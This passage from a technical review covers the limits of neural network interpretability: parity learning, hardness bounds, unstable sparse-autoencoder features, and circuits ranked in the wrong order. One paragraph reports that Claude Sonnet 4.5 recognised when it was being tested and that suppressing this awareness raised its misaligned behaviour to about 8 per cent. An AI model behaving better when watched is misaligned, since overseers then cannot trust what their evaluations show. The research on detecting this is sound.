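The average of f·x₁ is 1, so averaging f·xᵢ for each bit xᵢ reveals x₁. The average of f·x₂ is 0, but the average of f·x₁x₂ is 1, so once x₁ is known, averaging f·x₁xᵢ for each remaining bit xᵢ reveals x₂. The same method then finds x₃. With 100 input bits, this takes at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 averages. The function g gives no such partial results, so finding its three bits means searching among 161,700 triples.

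Functions like f are called staircases. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz generalise the idea with a measure called the leap in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). When a function's Fourier terms are listed in some order, each term introduces a certain number of new bits. The leap is the largest of these numbers, in the order that makes it smallest. They conjecture that a standard network with d inputs needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L that depends on only a few inputs, and about d steps if L is 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

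| Function | New bits in each term | Leap | Steps for 100 input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | 10 billion |

Adding an intermediate term, the product of the first three bits, to a six-bit parity makes it about a million times faster to learn, as the last two rows show.

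Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of normally distributed inputs. Their network has one hidden layer with smooth units, and they train its layers separately. The number of steps matches the lower bound for correlational queries, so gradient descent does about as well here as any method that relies on such queries. But the theory assumes a fresh example at every step, whereas real training usually reuses data. They conjecture that reuse would reduce the number of examples needed to about d^(L/2).

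In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on the sum of four products, taken over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The error fell in four stages, separated by long plateaus. On each plateau, the weights were near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account to convolutional and attention-based networks, which learn solutions that need few hidden units before more complex ones.

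### Training on sparse parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how well ordinary training learns parities of a few bits. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, and the hidden parity depended on two, three or four of them. The 15 main network designs included ordinary ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and networks with a single oscillating unit. For every combination of design, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

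These results are consistent with the parity lower bound, because there are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the number of bits in the parity, as the bound for statistical queries suggests. The exponent increased for larger inputs.

Most runs showed no visible improvement for a long time and then a sudden drop in error. Training does not appear to find the answer by random search, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples were used for training. Barak and colleagues show that the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits, and that training gradually amplifies this difference long before the error falls.

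Later work has used problems of similar difficulty. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares training methods on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. Each problem has between 79,800 and 230,300 candidates.

A larger network can reduce the number of steps but still require a lot of computation. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs a network that identifies any parity of k bits from a single round of gradients. For three bits out of 100, it has 14,850 hidden units, three for each possible pair of bits. The gradients show whether adding one more bit to a pair gives the hidden parity. A single unit can also identify the parity in one round, but only if the gradients are precise enough.

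### Missing data, curriculum and rewards

The evidence so far mostly supports the second premise for standard networks, but the third premise holds only if the investigator has what the developer had. Suppose a developer trains a network in 20 stages. The labels are x₁ in the first stage, x₁x₂ in the second, and so on up to a parity of 20 bits out of 100. Each stage adds one bit, so the developer can find all 20 from 1,810 averages of the labels. The finished network outputs only the final parity, so an investigator who is also limited to averages, but of the network's outputs, needs at least 540 trillion queries at a tolerance of 0.001.

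An investigator could solve this example with 101 label queries, so better access can sometimes make up for the missing curriculum, though not for every function. The original data can also matter because an investigator who labels their own inputs with the network's outputs learns what the network does on those inputs, which may not resemble the training inputs.

Language models also learn from rewards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent advances in reasoning mainly to training models first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, and analyses why the second phase improves on text prediction alone. Someone who has the text but not the reward signal can repeat only the first phase.

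### Same training data, different networks

An investigator who has everything used in training, including the random seed and the order of the examples, can repeat the training run exactly and get the same weights. But the copy is no easier to read than the original. A repeat that differs in some detail may produce a network that computes a different function.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, it got nearly all the other pairs right too. Copies of the network saved before and after this improvement would agree on the training data but disagree on most other inputs.

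The essay also gives evidence for the fourth premise. Networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, often develop internal activations that can be matched to each other by a simple linear transformation. This suggests that training tends to find similar solutions to natural tasks. But these comparisons use particular sets of inputs. Training does not directly constrain outputs for inputs unlike the training data, so two networks may still differ there.

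The addition example is also a problem for the fifth premise. The network that generalised represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by combining angles. A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would compute the same function by a different mechanism. An investigator could therefore reproduce every output of the network without learning how it adds.

### Stored keys and algorithms in the input

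Training can also produce functions that are infeasible to learn from their outputs. A model can memorise a random 128-bit key that appears in its training text, because the text gives every bit directly. It can also learn from worked examples to follow an algorithm described in a prompt. If a user then prompts it to apply a pseudorandom function with the memorised key and show only the result, an investigator who sees only these results cannot feasibly predict the results for new inputs.

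A model with the second skill can also be hard to analyse when it holds no secret. If it can check proposed solutions to a logic puzzle in its prompt, deciding whether any proposed solution would make it answer "yes" can be as hard as 3-SAT. Ordinary users may never enter such prompts, so these examples matter more for claims about every possible input than for claims about typical use.

### Natural assumptions that do not help enough

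Theorists have looked for a simple property that separates realistic networks from the hard ones. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) considered two-layer networks with weights drawn at random, for example from a normal distribution. They showed that no efficient algorithm learns most of these networks if it must work for every input distribution.

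Fixing the input distribution helps when there is only one hidden layer. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) adds a small random number to each hidden weight of an arbitrary network. An algorithm can then learn the network in polynomial time from normally distributed inputs, even if the network has many more hidden units than input dimensions. Such changes help partly because some hard networks depend on exact coincidences. For instance, all the weight vectors in the eight-unit network F lie in one plane, and random changes in a high-dimensional space would move them out of it.

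The same approach fails with another layer. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that networks with three layers of weights remain hard to learn on normally distributed inputs after small random changes to the weights. Networks with two layers also remain hard if the random changes apply to both the weights and an arbitrary input distribution. Both results assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) considers completely random weights, which amount to a very large change, and reaches the more favourable conclusion in its title. But training moves weights away from their random starting values, so this result does not settle the question for trained networks.

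Symmetry does not help enough either. Many networks give the same output when the input is rearranged in certain ways, such as shifting an image or renumbering the nodes of a graph. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, show that for functions of n bits with a symmetry group of size |G|, the number of statistical queries is at least

2ⁿ⁻¹·τ²/|G|

For 100 bits that can shift around a circle, |G| is only 100, so at a tolerance of 0.001 the bound is still about 6 × 10²¹ queries. If the bits can appear in any order, the function depends only on how many bits are on, and |G| is so large that the bound becomes trivial. Kiani and colleagues also proved that graph networks with a single layer of communication between nodes can be exponentially hard to learn.

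Another possible explanation is that realistic tasks have no bad local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck above the lowest loss. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs or small groups up a tree and can compute parities. They proved that even for the hardest functions such a network can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum. The difficulty comes from saddle points. For a parity of n bits, moving a small distance d from a half-learned solution lowers the loss by at most on the order of d^(n/2). With 100 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁻⁵⁰, far too little to guide training.

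### Learnable stages and interpretation

A large parity has no easier version to learn first. People on LessWrong have drawn hope for interpretability from this, because if gradient descent can learn a mechanism only by adding small pieces that each reduce the loss, researchers might be able to understand it one piece at a time. *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests that simple programs may lie along the paths that training takes to more complex ones, although it calls this speculative and notes that nobody has precisely defined a program inside a network.

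*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, another forum post, reports distinct stages in the training of transformers and proposes to study circuits as they form. For the 20-stage parity, an investigator with a saved copy of the network from the end of each stage could find the hidden bits with the same 1,810 averages, instead of 540 trillion. But this requires the developer to keep and share those copies. Training may also remove or rebuild earlier mechanisms, as happened when the addition network replaced memorised answers with an algorithm, so the mechanisms found at each stage may not together make up the final network.

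### Evidence that would settle the question

To show that trained networks form an easy class, researchers would have to recover networks they did not train, without the original data or curriculum. They could fix a recovery method in advance, apply it to networks of increasing size and measure how the computation needed to reach a given accuracy grows. They would need a wide range of sizes, since the sparse parity experiments followed one power law for small inputs and a worse one for larger inputs. They would also have to test unusual inputs and deliberately planted behaviours, because a method could score well on average and still fail on both.

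A theorem showing that trained networks are easier to recover than the worst case would need a property that training reliably produces and that a recovery algorithm can use. Low leap is one candidate, but the theory covers only functions that depend on a few inputs or directions, and researchers would still have to show that large trained networks resemble such functions. Low logit rank is another, but OLMo2-1b, the model measured in most detail, is not close enough to low logit rank for the learning algorithm's guarantee to apply.

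## What do the limits imply for interpretability methods in use?

The limits on an interpretability method depend on the access it uses. Researchers usually have a model's weights, so limits on outside querying do not directly apply to them. But most of their methods use the weights only to compute averages over activations, or to measure how an intervention changes the output on some set of prompts, and are therefore subject to the limits on that kind of access.

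### Matching methods to access models

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers fit to predict a label, such as whether a text is in French. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Circuit-discovery methods apply activation patching to many components or estimate the effect it would have. In circuit tracing, researchers replace blocks of the model with transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce a block's output from its input. They then trace how the transcoders' features influence one another on a single prompt.

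| Method | Access | Applies as proved | Applies only by analogy | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Averages over activations and labels | Parity bound, if the label is a parity of independent on–off directions | Parity bound for ordinary activations | Limits on label queries |
| Sparse autoencoder | Averages over activations, without labels | None | Lower bounds for averages | Liu's recovery of features in superposition, which needs chosen queries |
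| Activation patching and circuit discovery | Interventions, usually averaged over prompts | NP-hardness of always finding the smallest circuit | Limits on pooling local explanations | Parity bound |
| Circuit tracing | Averages to train the transcoders, then one prompt | Hardness of checking a transcoder on every input | Lower bounds for training with squared error | Limits on label queries |

Fitting a probe by least squares or full gradient descent uses only averages of activations and labels. If the label is a parity of independent on–off directions, the parity bound therefore applies, with activations in place of inputs. A linear probe then does no better than guessing, even for a parity of two directions.

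The parity bound does not cover patching, because patching compares outputs from two related runs. However, averaging the signed changes in output can still hide a relevant bit. Flipping one relevant bit of a parity raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, so the average change is zero even though every output changes. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this problem.

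A transcoder usually imitates a block with one hidden layer and is usually trained with squared error. Goel and colleagues proved their lower bound for this kind of training, but they assumed Gaussian inputs, and real activations may not be Gaussian. Researchers can also avoid the bound by reading the block's weights.

### A parity visible in the activations

Suppose a network has 100 on–off inputs and computes the parity of a hidden set of 20. Let s be the number of those 20 bits that are on. The first hidden unit outputs s, and 19 others output ReLU(s − 1), ReLU(s − 2) and so on up to ReLU(s − 19). The network's output is

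s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

which is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. By the parity bound, averages over inputs and outputs cannot feasibly reveal the hidden bits.

Averaging the first hidden unit's activation over random inputs identifies the 20 bits. For each of these bits, the average is 10.5 when the bit is on and 9.5 when it is off. For each of the other 80 bits, the average is 10 either way. About 2,000 random inputs are enough to tell the 20 bits from the other 80.

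However, these averages show only which bits the unit uses, not whether the output depends on them. Suppose the network had a second unit that counted 20 other bits but had an output weight of zero. Its activations would reveal those bits just as clearly, although they never affect the output. Patching distinguishes the two units because changing the second unit's activation leaves the output unchanged.

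### Features that change between training runs

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights often find different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

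Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature removed in the comparison. Many of the unstable features responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. As a group, though, they covered much the same part of activation space in each run.

For example, one run might find features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, while another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But the largest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none of them match. This failure is statistical. The activations do not single out one set of features, so more computing time would not help.

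The stability of an autoencoder's features also depends on its settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable at a sparsity setting of 64, but almost none were at 256. At the setting of 64, six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, so researchers can identify likely unstable features without training many autoencoders.

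Transcoders have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for features that matched a feature in a second training run, and for features that matched a single neuron in the original block.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match in another run | Share of all features | Those that also match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
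| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron-like features recur reliably. In the largest transcoder, however, about half of the recurring features did not match a neuron. They also replaced the block with its most active neurons and one trained linear correction. This replacement matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the block's output less accurately. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases.

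Two features that point in similar directions can still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity.

### Paraphrases and certified bounds

If a feature represents a meaning, it should usually stay active when someone rewords the text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features do so in sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language models. They listed the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If 10 features appear in both lists, the overlap is 10/30, or about 0.33.

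They searched for paraphrases that changed the features as much as possible. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap averaged over layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, which corresponds to keeping roughly 11 to 18 features. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. Other paraphrases may change the features even more, so these figures are upper bounds on the worst-case overlap.

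To get guarantees, Ladner and Althoff used a neural network verifier. For each layer, they defined a continuous region containing the activations from the paraphrases. The verifier computed an upper bound δ on how much any coordinate could differ between the original computation and its replacement anywhere in that region. For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, δ was below 1 in layer 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases caused in the model's own activations. In later layers, δ was larger.

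Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on such differences reduced the certified limit by about 90 per cent. But Ladner and Althoff could still certify only two or three of the top 20 features as staying in the list. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases.

The mismatch between the model and its replacement is mainly statistical. Standard training minimises the average error on ordinary text, which guarantees nothing about unusual inputs. Certification also has a computational limit, because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff certified each layer separately, but the certified region at layer 6 was about five times too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model.

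### Circuits ranked in the wrong order

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's output when they replace all signals from outside it. These replacements can disrupt the circuit. Suppose a unit in the circuit computes ReLU(u + v − 5), where u is 0 or 1 and carries the answer, and v comes from outside the circuit and is always 5. The unit outputs u in the intact model, but always outputs 0 if a researcher replaces v with 0. A different circuit that does not depend on v would score better, even if it gave the right answer on only 90 per cent of prompts.

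Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such errors occur. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size using two measures:

- **Faithfulness, F**, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, on one set of 100 prompts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
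- **Held-out behaviour, Q**, is usually the share of the circuit's answers that match the model's on 100 other prompts. For one task, it is the share of correct answers.

A misranking occurs when circuit B has a higher Q than circuit W, but W has a higher F. Geng and colleagues ran four automated discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks. The table shows how often misrankings occurred between circuits from the same method, and how much lower W's Q was than B's on average.

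| Discovery method | Misranked pairs, replacing signals with those from other prompts | Average loss in Q | Misranked pairs, replacing signals with zeros | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

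When signals are replaced with those from other prompts, the average losses are small. One prompt out of 100 can change Q by a full point, so some of these misrankings may be sampling noise. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made controlled changes to known circuits and found some much larger errors. On a task about comparing years, replacing signals with zeros misranked 53 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of about 26 points.

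To test the cause, they selected 100 misrankings that appeared on both sets of prompts and had a loss of at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits without changing the circuits themselves. This reversed the preference in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per case and counted a reversal only if the same set also worked on the other prompts.

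This is mainly a measurement failure. The discovery method has already found the better circuit, so a faster or more thorough search would not correct the score. Using another score might not help, since three common scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in about 8 per cent of comparisons. Q is also imperfect, because it too involves replacing signals outside the circuit, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

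### Explanations as answers to causal queries

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, where probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-discovery methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

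The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate that predicts the answers to causal queries, such as what the output would be if a certain component were zero. A researcher has to choose a distribution μ of queries, a class of permitted explanations and a measure D of the error in each answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e) ], with q drawn from μ

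Circuit faithfulness fits this pattern. The permitted explanations are circuits, the queries remove everything outside them, and D is the KL divergence.

Researchers can try only finitely many queries. The sample bound from learning theory gives a number that is enough, provided the queries are independent, each answer is either right or wrong, and some permitted explanation is always right. A model with 1,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, so about 70,000 queries are enough for 99 per cent accuracy. With 100 queries, the bound guarantees 90 per cent accuracy only if there are at most about 220 circuits to choose from.

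More queries of the same kind may not identify a single explanation. Suppose two components both copy an input bit x, and the network outputs the larger of the two copies. A circuit with either component alone reproduces the output, and the two circuits are the same size. But removing just one component, whichever it is, doesn't change the full network's output, so neither is the only mechanism. The explanation that either component is enough fits all of these results.

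*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such redundancy overdetermination and recommends richer interventions to deal with it. For methods that only predict outputs or labels, it recommends narrowing the class of permitted explanations. It also recommends repeating the analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, because a real network with no relevant structure would beat all 20 by chance only one time in 21.

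These failures are mostly statistical, because the available answers fit more than one explanation. But it is a measurement failure to treat a probe's ability to read a concept from a layer as evidence that the network uses that concept.

### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards a complete understanding of neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for one. In a September 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that this most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December, Nanda and his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach. It recommends judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, measurable tasks linked to a practical safety goal.

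*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) discusses Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda notes in the paper that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

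The DeepMind team also criticises its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity, but found it hard to say what better scores meant. The team learned more by testing the features on proxy tasks. For example, it expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of complete understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give a warning before it fails. He also thinks researchers can measure progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits with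 about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, compared with more than two dozen whole attention heads in a well-known circuit from 2022. However, the new circuits come from models trained specifically to be easier to interpret.

One commenter objected that fully answering even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. The hardness results for white-box access support this objection in the worst case, but they do not show that it holds for every trained model. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a different problem in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

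The pragmatic approach also has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if work has to beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that improves the metric will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. Joshi and colleagues accept that proxy tasks are useful but argue that researchers need causal assumptions to know when success on a proxy should carry over to new situations.

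Barez and colleagues list both approaches among six current research orientations, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the more ambitious one. It would be hard to tell when they had succeeded, because the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. Researchers also disagree on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

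### What a claim of global validity should report

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims needed. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating those assumptions separately. A second review of 30 papers had similar results, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so it cannot show what the main texts contained. Lin and Liu recommend that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

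Researchers who make a claim about a whole model need to report what access they had to it, what they assumed, which inputs the claim covers and what guarantee it carries. The table shows how they could do this for two claims that are narrower than they might appear.

| What to report | A search finds no harmful output | A circuit matches an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs on 3 million prompts | All weights, with a verifier |
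| Assumptions | The prompts are independent, and the checker recognises every harmful output | The verifier is correct, and replacing outside signals with zeros is a fair test |
| Inputs covered | Prompts drawn at random from last month's use | Every input within a set distance of one image |
| Guarantee | With 95 per cent confidence, about one such prompt in a million or fewer gives a harmful output | The outputs never differ by more than a set amount |

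To extend the first claim to every prompt, the researchers would need to prove that the model has a property that rules out harmful outputs on the prompts they did not test. To extend the second claim to every input, they would need certified regions that together cover the whole input space. Even then, the certificate would show only that the circuit reproduces the classifier's outputs, not that the intact classifier relies on that circuit alone.
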